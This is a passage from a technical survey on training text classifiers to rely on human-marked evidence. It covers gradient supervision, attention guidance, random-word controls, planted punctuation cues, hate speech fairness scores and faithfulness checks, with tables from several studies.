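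Edited pairs work for some texts where highlighting fails. If the editor changes "not worth seeing" to "worth seeing", the difference is exactly the negation. If the editor makes a harmless comment toxic by adding an insult, the pair contains the evidence that the harmless version lacks. Edited pairs help less with sarcasm, because the editor may have to rewrite the sentence, and the difference then includes many words. The method also assumes that the gradient is a good guide to the effect of the whole edit, which is less certain the more the two versions differ.

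Teney and colleagues tested the method on IMDb film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Crowdworkers had edited the original texts in both datasets to change their labels. The classifiers were small and averaged word embeddings, ignoring word order. The loss required two extra backward passes per batch. The best $\lambda$ was 20 for the reviews and 0.01 for the sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy. In the last column, examples are paired at random to test whether the correct pairing matters.

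| Test data | Original texts | Edited texts added | Gradient supervision | Random pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb, original | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| IMDb, edited | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Twitter posts | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| SNLI, original | 42.0 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| SNLI, edited | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
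| MultiNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

Gradient supervision gave the highest accuracy on every test, but for the reviews, most of the improvement came from the edited texts. Adding them as ordinary training data raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points, and gradient supervision added another 2.5.

The review classifier is also an unusually easy case. It is linear in the averaged embedding, so its gradient points in the same direction for every review, and the loss only has to change the direction of a single weight vector. It is unsurprising that random pairs fail here, because a $\lambda$ of 20 forces that vector towards meaningless directions.

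The classifier for sentence pairs had several layers, so its gradient could differ from text to text. Adding the edited texts alone lowered its accuracy, and gradient supervision more than made up the drop. But on MultiNLI, which is drawn from different sources than the training data, gradient supervision recovered 3.3 points with random pairs, compared with 4.4 with correct pairs. Most of the gain there may therefore come from constraining the gradient at all, whatever its direction. All these accuracies are also low for a task with three labels, and Teney and colleagues left testing on transformers to later work.

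## Tests with planted cues and with new data

Researchers have tested evidence-guided training in two main ways. Some plant a spurious cue in the training texts and then test the classifier on texts where the cue is missing or points to the wrong label. Others train on ordinary texts and measure accuracy on texts from a different source, though this accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to spurious cues.

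### What each test measures

Suppose a classifier goes by a planted cue in a share $r$ of the texts that contain it, and judges the rest by their other words with accuracy $a$. If the cue points to the correct label throughout one test set and to the wrong label throughout another, the two accuracies are

$$A_{\text{cued}} = r + (1-r)\,a, \qquad A_{\text{flipped}} = (1-r)\,a$$

The difference between them is $r$ regardless of how well the classifier uses the other words, so it directly estimates reliance on the cue. Accuracy on clean texts, which do not contain the cue, is $a$.

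In new data the cue may occur equally often with both labels. Accuracy is then $r/2 + (1-r)\,a$, which depends on both $r$ and $a$. With $r = 0.4$ and $a = 0.8$ it is 68%. Halving $r$ raises it to 74%, but so does raising $a$ to 0.9 with $r$ unchanged. Steadier training or less memorising of the training texts could raise $a$ without changing how much the classifier relies on the cue.

### Gains on new data, 2020 to 2022

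Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used explanations to teach a student model to reproduce a teacher's answers. The student received the teacher's explanations during training but not during testing. Explanations from people helped, and the benefit correlated with a simple measure of their quality. Guiding the student's attention worked better than a multitask method, especially with few examples.

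The training sets were small, with at most 1,200 examples for one task and 2,500 for the other, and there was no test on out-of-distribution data. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) pointed out both limits in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* and trained BERT on a much larger dataset, 550,152 sentence pairs from SNLI.

The attention targets combined the words annotators had highlighted with the words in their written explanations. For a pair about a swimming dog and a dog asleep in bed, the explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", so "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" count as evidence. The written explanations also helped with neutral pairs, in which annotators could highlight only the second sentence. The loss was the squared error between the target and the attention of the summary token in the last layer. It covered only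 the three of the layer's 12 heads that had helped most when each was guided alone.

As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled each target among the words of the same sentence. The table gives accuracy, averaged over 25 runs with different random starting points for the guided and unguided classifiers.

| Test data | Unguided | Evidence | Shuffled evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
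| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI (average of two test sets) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | not given |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | not given |

SNLI-hard comes closest to testing whether a classifier relies on spurious cues. It contains the SNLI pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it reads only the second sentence, so cues in that sentence help little. The gain from guidance was 0.8 points, twice the gain on SNLI as a whole. The gain on HANS, the set built to expose reliance on shared words, was larger but less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of datasets tested. Guidance did not help on ANLI, which people wrote to be difficult for classifiers.

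These improvements are small, but the control makes them fairly convincing. Training with shuffled targets left the classifier slightly worse than no guidance, so it mattered which words the target favoured. Guidance also moved attention towards the first sentence and the separator after it, which received 23% of the summary token's attention in ordinary BERT and 51% when all 12 heads were guided. With DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, guidance raised SNLI accuracy by only 0.1 points, from 92.59% to 92.69%.

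Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported larger gains in *ER-TEST*. They fine-tuned BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on the short film-review sentences of SST and tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and full-length film reviews. The table shows accuracy over three runs for gradient-times-input attributions, with mean absolute error as the distance. In the last row, the marks came from two general sentiment dictionaries, not from people who had read the sentences.

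| | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unguided | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Evidence spans | 94.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| Dictionary words | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Guidance hardly changed accuracy on SST but raised it by five points on long film reviews. The dictionary did at least as well as the evidence spans on all three new datasets, so this gain did not require anyone to mark the evidence for each label. The evidence spans did better only in the harder tests that used edited or artificial sentences.

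The gain also did not grow steadily with the number of marks. Accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with marks on a random 5% of the training sentences, but with marks on a random half it was 89.8%, the same as without guidance. Results varied by several points between runs, so these differences may be due to chance, but they do not suggest that the classifier learned anything from the marks that it could not have learned without them.

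With 1,000 labelled sentences to start from, spending half an hour marking evidence improved accuracy on new data about as much as spending 24 hours labelling more sentences. At the measured speed, an annotator can mark only about 49 sentences in half an hour. The paper's main comparisons are all with unguided training, so they do not show whether the evidence marked in those 49 sentences caused the improvement. Testing that would require marking random words in the same sentences and training again.

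On sentence pairs, the best distance (the order loss) raised macro-F1 from 76.2 to 79.1 on the training dataset and from 46.2 to 55.3 on MNLI. Even the higher scores are far below BERT's in Stacey and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the unguided classifier was undertrained and that almost any help would have improved it a lot.

Two further tests in *ER-TEST* measure reliance on spurious cues more directly. The first uses contrast sets, in which people edit test texts slightly so that the correct label changes. A classifier that depends on the unedited words then fails. Unguided sentiment classifiers were 3.3 points less accurate on the edited texts than on the originals, and guided ones were 1.3 points less accurate. The second test uses artificial sentences. Guided classifiers generally failed less often on negation, typing errors and changes of vocabulary. But guidance brought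 no general improvement on name cues such as "Spielberg", which were tested by changing only the name in a sentence, for example from "Nolan" to "Rajeev" in "Nolan is a great director".

### Guiding attention to random words

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, compared guiding attention to marked words with guiding it to random ones. For each training text, they randomly picked as many words as were marked, choosing unmarked words wherever the text had enough of them. This control is harsher than shuffling because it steers the classifier away from the evidence. They describe a random baseline as previously unexplored, which overlooks the shuffled targets of Stacey and colleagues, but they tested the idea on many more tasks.

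The experiments covered BERT and DeBERTa, training sets of 100, 200 and 500 texts as well as complete datasets, and five distances between attention and target. They also included the entropy term that rewards evenly spread attention. There were three tasks:

- For sentiment, the training data were IMDb film reviews or SST sentences, and the new data were DynaSent (two sets of deliberately difficult sentences), Yelp reviews and SFU product reviews.
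- For hate speech, the classifiers learned from HateXplain, a set of social media posts, and faced posts from three other collections.
- For stance, they learned from VAST, a set of newspaper comments for or against a topic, and faced two sets of tweets.

The next table shows BERT's results after training on IMDb reviews with squared error as the distance. Each figure is the macro-F1 averaged over the four new sentiment datasets, with three runs per dataset.

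| Training reviews | Unguided | Random words | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1,472 (all) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

With 500 reviews, guidance to evidence raised the average by 24 points, and guidance to random words raised it by 21. Without the random-word control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the annotators' choice of evidence. Guidance to evidence did much better than guidance to random words with 100 reviews but slightly worse with 200, and with the full dataset all three methods, including unguided training, performed about equally well. The unguided runs on 500 reviews also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.24 on the individual datasets, compared with at most 0.04 for either kind of guidance. Some of the unguided runs probably failed to learn the task, and much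 of the benefit of guidance may come from preventing such failures.

Guidance with random words matched or beat guidance with evidence in other tests too. On one of the two tweet datasets, BERT trained on all the stance comments scored 0.28 without guidance. With the order loss, it scored 0.39 when guided by evidence and 0.48 when guided by random words, but with the mean absolute error, evidence scored higher (0.36 against 0.30). Guidance also lowered some scores. DeBERTa trained on all the IMDb reviews averaged 0.78 on the new sentiment data without guidance and 0.60 with squared-error guidance, whether the target was evidence or random words.

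For hate speech, guidance brought no consistent improvement on new data. Some of these results need caution because the published tables contain duplicate scores. BERT's in-distribution scores for SST and HateXplain are the same to the last digit, and most of DeBERTa's new-data scores for SST and VAST are the same whether guidance used evidence or random words. A copying error there would make the random-word control look better than it was. BERT's IMDb results do not have this problem.

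The way Herrewijnen and colleagues built their targets may also have narrowed the difference. They passed the zeros and ones through a softmax, which gives a marked word only $e \approx 2.7$ times the target of an unmarked one. An average IMDb review has 489 tokens, 33 of them marked, so the evidence receives

$$\frac{33e}{33e + 456} \approx 0.16$$

of the target attention. Even a classifier that matched the target perfectly would give 84% of its attention to unmarked words. Dividing the target among the marked words alone, as Stacey and colleagues did, would give the evidence 100%. In long texts, then, the evidence target and the random target were both close to even attention, and a sharper target might have separated them more. This does not apply to two of the five distances, which use only the positions of the marks.

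### Less memorising as an explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute most of the general gain to noise. Adding a loss that has little to do with the labels disturbs training and makes it harder for the classifier to memorise the training texts. Statisticians have long known that adding noise during training can act like a penalty on complex solutions.

To test this, the study shuffled the labels of the training texts. The words then carry no information about the labels, so a classifier can improve on its training data only by memorising individual texts. Unguided BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps, and unguided DeBERTa after about 70. The guided classifiers did not settle into memorising, and their loss curves looked much the same whether they were guided by evidence or by random words.

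The experiment shows that guidance makes memorising harder, whichever words it favours. It does not prove that this caused the gains on new data, but the explanation fits the IMDb results, where the advantage over unguided training disappears once BERT has all 1,472 reviews. It may also explain why shuffled targets did not help in the earlier work on sentence pairs. With more than half a million examples, memorising is less of a problem, so a meaningless target has only drawbacks. Not every extra loss on attention has this effect, however, since the entropy term left performance about the same as without guidance.

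### Planted exclamation marks and question marks

If less memorising were the whole explanation, evidence and random words should also work equally well against a known spurious cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted one in the punctuation of 500 IMDb reviews. In 25%, 50% or 75% of the reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in negative ones. The wording did not change, so the correct label stayed the same.

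They then tested each classifier on reviews with the same link, on reviews with the link reversed, and on unaltered reviews. The random words never included exclamation marks or question marks, so both kinds of guidance drew attention away from the cue. Comparing the two shows whether it matters which words the guidance drew attention towards.

The table gives macro-F1 averaged over three runs, with squared error for BERT and mean absolute error for DeBERTa. All of these classifiers scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on reviews with the original link.

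| | Flipped: unguided | Flipped: random | Flipped: evidence | Clean: unguided | Clean: random | Clean: evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, 25% cued | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| BERT, 50% cued | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BERT, 75% cued | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, 25% cued | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa, 50% cued | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
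| DeBERTa, 75% cued | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Unguided BERT followed the punctuation cue almost every time it was present, even when only a quarter of its training reviews had it. The difference between its scores on cued and flipped reviews, which roughly estimates $r$, was 0.93. Guidance with random words lowered this to 0.91, and guidance with evidence lowered it to 0.73. Even with evidence, the classifier still followed the punctuation in most of the flipped reviews.

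The row for BERT with 75% of reviews cued shows the difference between the two quantities most clearly. Guidance to evidence raised the clean score from 0.55 to 0.83, while the flipped score stayed near zero. BERT had learned to recognise praise and criticism in reviews without the planted punctuation, but it still followed the punctuation wherever it appeared. In terms of the simple model, $a$ rose and $r$ barely changed. A test on new reviews with normal punctuation would have shown the gain of 28 points but not the remaining reliance on the planted punctuation.

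DeBERTa relied on the cue less to begin with, and guidance with evidence reduced that reliance further. With 75% of reviews cued, the flipped score was 0.05 without guidance, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with evidence. Here random words also helped, so part of the improvement may come from guidance's general effect on training.

The flipped score means little without the clean score, because a classifier that gives every review the same label still gets a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on any balanced test set. With the order loss and 75% of reviews cued, DeBERTa's flipped score was 0.45, higher than any in the table for that share, but its clean score had fallen to 0.69, so some runs had evidently learned little. With the mean absolute error, the clean score was 0.94, which rules out poor learning as the explanation for the flipped score of 0.37.

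Three runs are too few for firm conclusions about any single cell. The 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.24, so one good run could account for much of it. That standard deviation is itself doubtful, because the standard deviations for evidence are exactly the same at all three shares of cued reviews. DeBERTa's average squared-error scores are also identical for evidence and random words, and its average unguided scores are identical to those with the entropy term.

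The pattern across all the distances is more persuasive. Excluding DeBERTa's squared-error results leaves 27 pairs of flipped scores. Evidence scored higher than random words in 16 pairs and lower in two, both with the order loss. The other nine were ties, most of them because both scores were zero.

With half the reviews cued, raising the penalty weight clearly improved the flipped score when the target was evidence, and widened the advantage over random words. The main settings were chosen for the best classification of held-out reviews, so the table may understate what stronger guidance to evidence can achieve.

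Reduced memorisation cannot explain why training with evidence works better than training with random words, because both losses interfere with training in much the same way and neither favours the cue. The most likely explanation is that the evidence target, unlike random words, gives the classifier an alternative to the punctuation by making words of praise and criticism easier to learn from. This is also consistent with the incomplete effect, since the classifier can still use both the words and the punctuation.

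Herrewijnen and colleagues also looked for the change with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's contribution from the model's outputs on many partly masked versions of the text. They measured agreement with the evidence as the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. For BERT with 75% of reviews cued, the attention scores had an agreement of 0.69 when training was guided by evidence, 0.47 when it was guided by random words and 0.49 without guidance. The corresponding SHAP figures were 0.55, 0.52 and 0.54. The SHAP scores barely changed despite the large improvement on clean reviews.

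### Explanation scores and fairness in hate speech detection

Work on hate speech has used evidence spans both to make a classifier's explanations resemble human ones and to stop it from treating the name of a group as a sign of hate. Making the explanations more like human ones does not guarantee that the classifier will stop treating group names this way.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab for *HateXplain*. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three of them also marked the words that justified the label, about five and a half on average. During training, a cross-entropy penalty pushed the attention in BERT's last layer towards the average of these marks. Normal posts had no marked words, so their target was attention spread evenly across the post.

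Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, applied a method called Supervised Rational Attention to the same posts. It adds a loss equal to the squared error between the attention of one of BERT's 144 heads and a target that includes each word marked by at least half of the available annotators. The added loss omits normal posts.

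Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, applied the method to 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments from Instagram, but their annotators instead marked the words that express a moral judgement, for example about harm, fairness or loyalty. They hoped that moral judgements would carry over between cultures and contexts better than insults do. The classifier was BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT.

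All three papers measure fairness with the same three scores. Each is an area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier rates a toxic post as more toxic than a harmless one, but the posts in the comparison differ:

- The subgroup score compares toxic and harmless posts that mention the same group.
- The false-alarm score compares harmless posts that mention the group with toxic posts that do not. It is low if the group's name alone makes a post look toxic.
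- The missed-toxicity score compares toxic posts that mention the group with harmless posts that do not.

*HateXplain* combines the scores for ten groups using an average that gives the most weight to the lowest values. None of the three scores measures reliance directly, because the posts differ in much more than the name. In the table, agreement is the token-level F1 between the words with the highest attention and the marked words.

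| | Macro-F1 | Agreement with marks | Subgroup | False alarms | Missed toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, guided (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT, one head guided (Eilertsen and colleagues) | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |
| BERTimbau (Vargas and colleagues) | 0.903 | 0.846 | 0.938 | 0.972 | 0.937 |
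| BERTimbau, guided (Vargas and colleagues) | 0.911 | 0.896 | 0.930 | 0.969 | 0.920 |

In the *HateXplain* experiment, guidance improved BERT's scores on all three fairness measures and made it slightly more accurate, but its attention agreed less with the marks than before. A closer match between attention and evidence therefore cannot explain the fairness gains. In an older recurrent network, guidance raised agreement with the marks from 0.369 to 0.506 and the subgroup score from 0.653 to 0.691, but lowered the false-alarm score from 0.662 to 0.636. The paper's text nevertheless states that guidance helped on all the bias measures.

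Supervised Rational Attention achieved the closest match on these posts. On a stricter measure of agreement, which counts only spans that overlap by more than half, it scored 0.539, compared with 0.120 for the guided BERT of 2020. Accuracy hardly changed. Two of its three fairness scores were lower than the 2020 model's, and the third, for missed toxicity, was higher. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between better explanations and some aspects of fairness.

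Their comparison across penalty weights is more informative, because everything else stayed the same. As the weight rose from 0 to 100, the stricter agreement score for the explanation climbed from 0.019 to 0.572. The subgroup score, which measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless posts about the same group, stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, and macro-F1 was also stable. Only one of the 144 heads was guided, so the rest of the network could presumably go on working much as before.

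The prediction does change in one of their examples, a hateful post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. Ordinary BERT spread its attention over neutral words and gave "hate speech" a probability of 7%. With guidance, attention moved to the words of the comparison and the probability rose to 39%, although "offensive" remained the most likely label.

The paper also reports that removing 335 test posts with doubtful labels raises macro-F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. But the search for doubtful labels started from model predictions, so it was likely to find posts that the classifier had got wrong. The higher score is therefore not a fair estimate of the classifier's performance.

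With moral marks, agreement rose from 0.846 to 0.896 and accuracy from 90.3% to 91.1%. The test set had about 700 comments, so the accuracy gain represents six comments. The paper's text gives a smaller gain, which does not match its table. All three fairness scores fell slightly. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, which is reasonable for changes this small, but there is no sign that guidance reduced reliance on group names.

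They also report that their explanations agree better with human marks than those of Supervised Rational Attention on the same comments, scoring 0.836 against 0.716 on the stricter measure. But their BERTimbau model scored 0.761 without guidance, so more than a third of the advantage over the earlier method was present before any guidance. That part probably comes from the change in the marks or the scoring procedure.

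None of the three papers guides attention to random words or plants a cue in its main comparisons. The fairness gains in *HateXplain*, the clearest of the three, could therefore have the same source as the general gains on film reviews. Repeating the *HateXplain* experiment with randomly chosen words marked as evidence, and then swapping only the group names in the test posts, would show whether they do.

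## Whether matching human highlights changes what the model uses

When Eilertsen and colleagues guided one of BERT's attention heads, its attention moved close to the words people had marked, but accuracy and the subgroup fairness score hardly changed. This is hard to square with the reasoning behind evidence-guided training, which has four steps:

1. The attribution describes the classifier, so the words with high scores are the ones its output depends on.
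2. The added loss moves the attribution towards the evidence spans.
3. The classifier therefore relies more on the marked words and less on the others.
4. Evidence holds in new data, whereas spurious cues often do not, so the classifier does better there.

Training a classifier to match human highlights changes what it relies on only if the attribution still describes the classifier after training. Training can lower the added loss by changing what the predictions depend on, or by changing only the quantities in the attribution formula. Because the loss is equally low in both cases, researchers tell them apart by comparing the guided attribution, which is part of the training loss, with non-guided attributions, which are used only as checks.

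Even before any guidance, the attribution may describe the classifier poorly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only with respect to a particular set of edits and a tolerance for error. One of its conditions, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for those edits. If the edits mask words, the model must have seen masked texts during training. Gradient methods violate another condition, agreement, because the model's response to a tiny change in an embedding does not match the effect of the larger change a person has in mind. Attention weights are an even less direct guide because they record where a layer draws information from, not how that information affects the label.

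### Checking with attributions outside the loss

In a study presented at COLING in January 2025, Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, the long-text transformer used in *ER-TEST*, on 6,920 film-review sentences from SST-2. They averaged the main results over 15 random seeds. An automatic rule derived the evidence spans from sentiment labels that people had given to individual phrases, so nobody had marked the reasons for a whole sentence's label.

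Separate runs guided top-layer attention, attention rollout (which combines the attention of all layers) and gradient-times-input. Two slower methods served only as checks:

- ALTI estimates how much each position contributes to a layer's output. It takes account of the vectors that attention passes on as well as the attention weights, and then combines the layers much as rollout does.
- DecompX divides every internal vector into shares belonging to the individual input words and carries these shares through the whole network. One version also includes the final classification layer.

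The table shows agreement with the evidence on held-out SST-2 sentences. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. The rows give the attribution the loss guided, and the columns give the attribution the researchers measured afterwards.

| Guided | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-times-input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with final layer |
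|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Gradient-times-input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised its agreement with human highlights from 35.6 to 78.6, but both versions of DecompX stayed at about 58. ALTI rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because its calculation includes the altered top layer. Guiding rollout or gradient-times-input barely changed even the guided attribution, so for those two methods the argument already fails at the claim that training changes the attribution. The experiments used the penalty weight $\lambda$ that gave the best classification, which was evidently too small to change these two attributions much.

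A second check compared the full ranking of words in guided and unguided classifiers, using the correlation between two unguided runs with different random seeds as the baseline. After attention guidance, only the attention rankings differed more than a change of seed would explain.

### A change confined to the top layer

Ferreira and colleagues also calculated agreement layer by layer and found that attention guidance had changed only the top layer. They conclude that the network can "hack" the loss by continuing to process unmarked words in lower layers, which the loss does not cover.

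An extreme case shows how this is possible. Suppose the lower layers have already placed the same vector $v$, a summary of the whole sentence, at every position. If the top layer gives position $i$ the attention weight $a_i$, the summary token receives

$$\sum_i a_i v = v\sum_i a_i = v$$

because the weights add up to one. Training could then match the evidence target perfectly without changing any prediction. In a real network the positions hold different vectors, so moving attention does affect the output, but the lower layers can adjust to offset much of the effect.

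Results from hate speech classification also suggest that a model can match human highlights without changing how it decides. Eilertsen and colleagues found that classification and agreement scores varied little whichever attention head they guided in the upper half of BERT. If matching the highlights required BERT to decide differently, the choice of head would probably matter more.

The same study also measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the words with the highest attention are removed, a check that needs no second attribution method. Confidence fell by 0.447 for ordinary BERT and by 0.417 for the guided version, although the stricter agreement score had risen from 0.130 to 0.539. The guided attention therefore matched human highlights much more closely but did not pick out more influential words. However, the guided version's high-attention words better supported the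 prediction on their own. With only those words as input, confidence was 0.057 lower than on the full text for ordinary BERT and 0.013 higher for the guided version. The figures for ordinary BERT come from the *HateXplain* paper, so small differences between the two models may reflect the setup.

This test removes different words from each classifier's input, so it cannot show whether reliance on the *marked* words grew. The 2019 saliency learning experiments did remove the marked words from both classifiers' inputs. They showed that reliance on those words grew, but by far less than the guided gradients suggested.

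### Forcing a match throughout the network

To find out what happens when the attribution really does reach its target, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the fixed $\lambda$ with the bound $b$ on the distance $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$ between attribution and evidence. The usual way to solve such a problem is to let $\lambda$ vary:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} - b\big)$$

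While the distance exceeds $b$, the bracket is positive, so the maximisation raises $\lambda$. Once the distance is below $b$, $\lambda$ shrinks and training shifts back toward fitting the labels.

The bound $b$ was set close to the lowest distance that training could reach, and a version of a constrained classifier was accepted only if its distance on held-out sentences was less than $1.1b$. No run with a fixed $\lambda$ in the main experiments had met the bound.

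| Guided, with constraint | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-times-input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with final layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Gradient-times-input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

With top-layer attention, DecompX was slightly below its unguided value of 57.5 even under the constraint. With rollout, DecompX rose to 81.3 and every other measure rose, with improvement across all the layers. Gradient-times-input also raised every measure, but it raised the checks less.

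Rollout has this wider effect because its formula includes every layer. The rollout scores $a_l$ after layer $l$ depend partly on the scores $a_{l-1}$ from the layer below, so their derivative with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ contains the term

$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial a_{l-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

The second factor contains a similar term for the next layer down, and so on to the bottom layer. A loss on rollout therefore acts on the attention weights of every layer. A loss on top-layer attention has no such terms for the lower layers, so it can change them only through their effect on the top layer's attention weights.

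A network could also meet the rollout constraint without relying more on the marked words. Rollout ignores the size of the vectors that attention passes on, so an unmarked word could keep its influence through a small weight and a large vector. But ALTI and DecompX take the vectors into account, and both rose sharply, so the classifiers trained with the rollout constraint probably do rely more on the marked words.

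### More plausible and less accurate

According to the last step of the argument, these classifiers should have done better on new data, but they did worse. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The 399 long film reviews average 786 tokens, and the Amazon reviews are of films and television programmes.

| | SST-2 test | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unguided | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
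| Attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient-times-input, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Ordinary guidance gave small gains on new data. The largest, from 91.0 to 93.1 on long film reviews, is about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The gain on Yelp is smaller but more certain. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad runs. On the long reviews, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 without guidance to 2.4 with attention guidance.

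Rollout guidance with a fixed $\lambda$ improved the long-review score almost as much, to 92.7, although it raised rollout's agreement by less than a point and left DecompX's unchanged. If that gain is real, a better match with the evidence cannot have caused it. Reduced memorising is a much better explanation, and is the one Herrewijnen and colleagues give for their similar results with random words.

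Constrained gradient-times-input had a low score of 75.8, but part of the drop probably reflects unstable training rather than the effect of relying on evidence. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so the researchers trained extra networks to obtain 15 usable ones. Even among those, the standard deviation on long reviews was 15.1.

Constrained rollout is a cleaner test. It lowered F1 by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the four new datasets and by 3.3 points on SST-2 itself, so the constraint seems to have harmed classification in general, not just on new data. One likely reason is that the target assigns zero to unmarked words even when they change the meaning. The result counts against matching this target exactly, but a looser or better target might still help. Ferreira and colleagues suggest letting the network learn which evidence spans to use.

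Neither a classifier's F1 nor its plausibility on SST-2 predicted its F1 on new data, the long film reviews. Plausibility on the reviews did not predict it either, although this comparison was limited to gradient-times-input because ALTI and DecompX could not handle long texts. A developer who picks the version with the most human-looking attributions therefore has no reason to expect the best performance on new data.

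Herrewijnen and colleagues, by contrast, found that classifiers with higher F1 also tended to have SHAP scores that matched the evidence more closely. Some of their classifiers were trained on only 100 texts, and some of those had barely learned the task. Most of Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers, however, scored above 90 on film reviews. Plausibility may therefore help identify classifiers that failed to learn the task without helping to distinguish between good ones.

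### How much the checks can show

Ferreira and colleagues studied only sentiment classification, with one pretrained network. They argue that other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, because their questions concern the method itself. This is reasonable for the weakness of top-layer attention, since the example with identical vectors does not depend on the task. It is less convincing for the effect on accuracy, because Kamp and colleagues found that gains across domains depended on both the task and the model. Among the earlier studies they list, Carton and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy by 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, but Kozlova and colleagues (2024) mostly found no improvement when they used eye-tracking data to guide models in working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to.

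A more serious limitation is that Ferreira and colleagues inferred reliance from attributions alone, without testing the guided classifiers with a cue removed or reversed. A defender of evidence-guided training can reply that ALTI and DecompX are also imperfect and may have missed changes that attention guidance made to the classifier.

The study partly answers this question. The researchers kept or removed the words that each attribution method scored highest, then measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. DecompX and ALTI were the most accurate methods on this test. But the researchers ran it on the unguided classifier, and the ranking may not hold for guided ones. *How to Probe* (2025) found that attributions in image classifiers depend strongly on how the final classification layer is trained, even though that layer holds less than 10% of the network's parameters.

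Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) planted cues in reviews and guided BERT's attention to evidence. When 75% of reviews contained a cue, guidance greatly improved BERT's F1 on clean reviews but hardly changed its SHAP scores. They suggest two explanations, which may both be true: guidance changes the decision process only subtly, or SHAP fails to detect the change.

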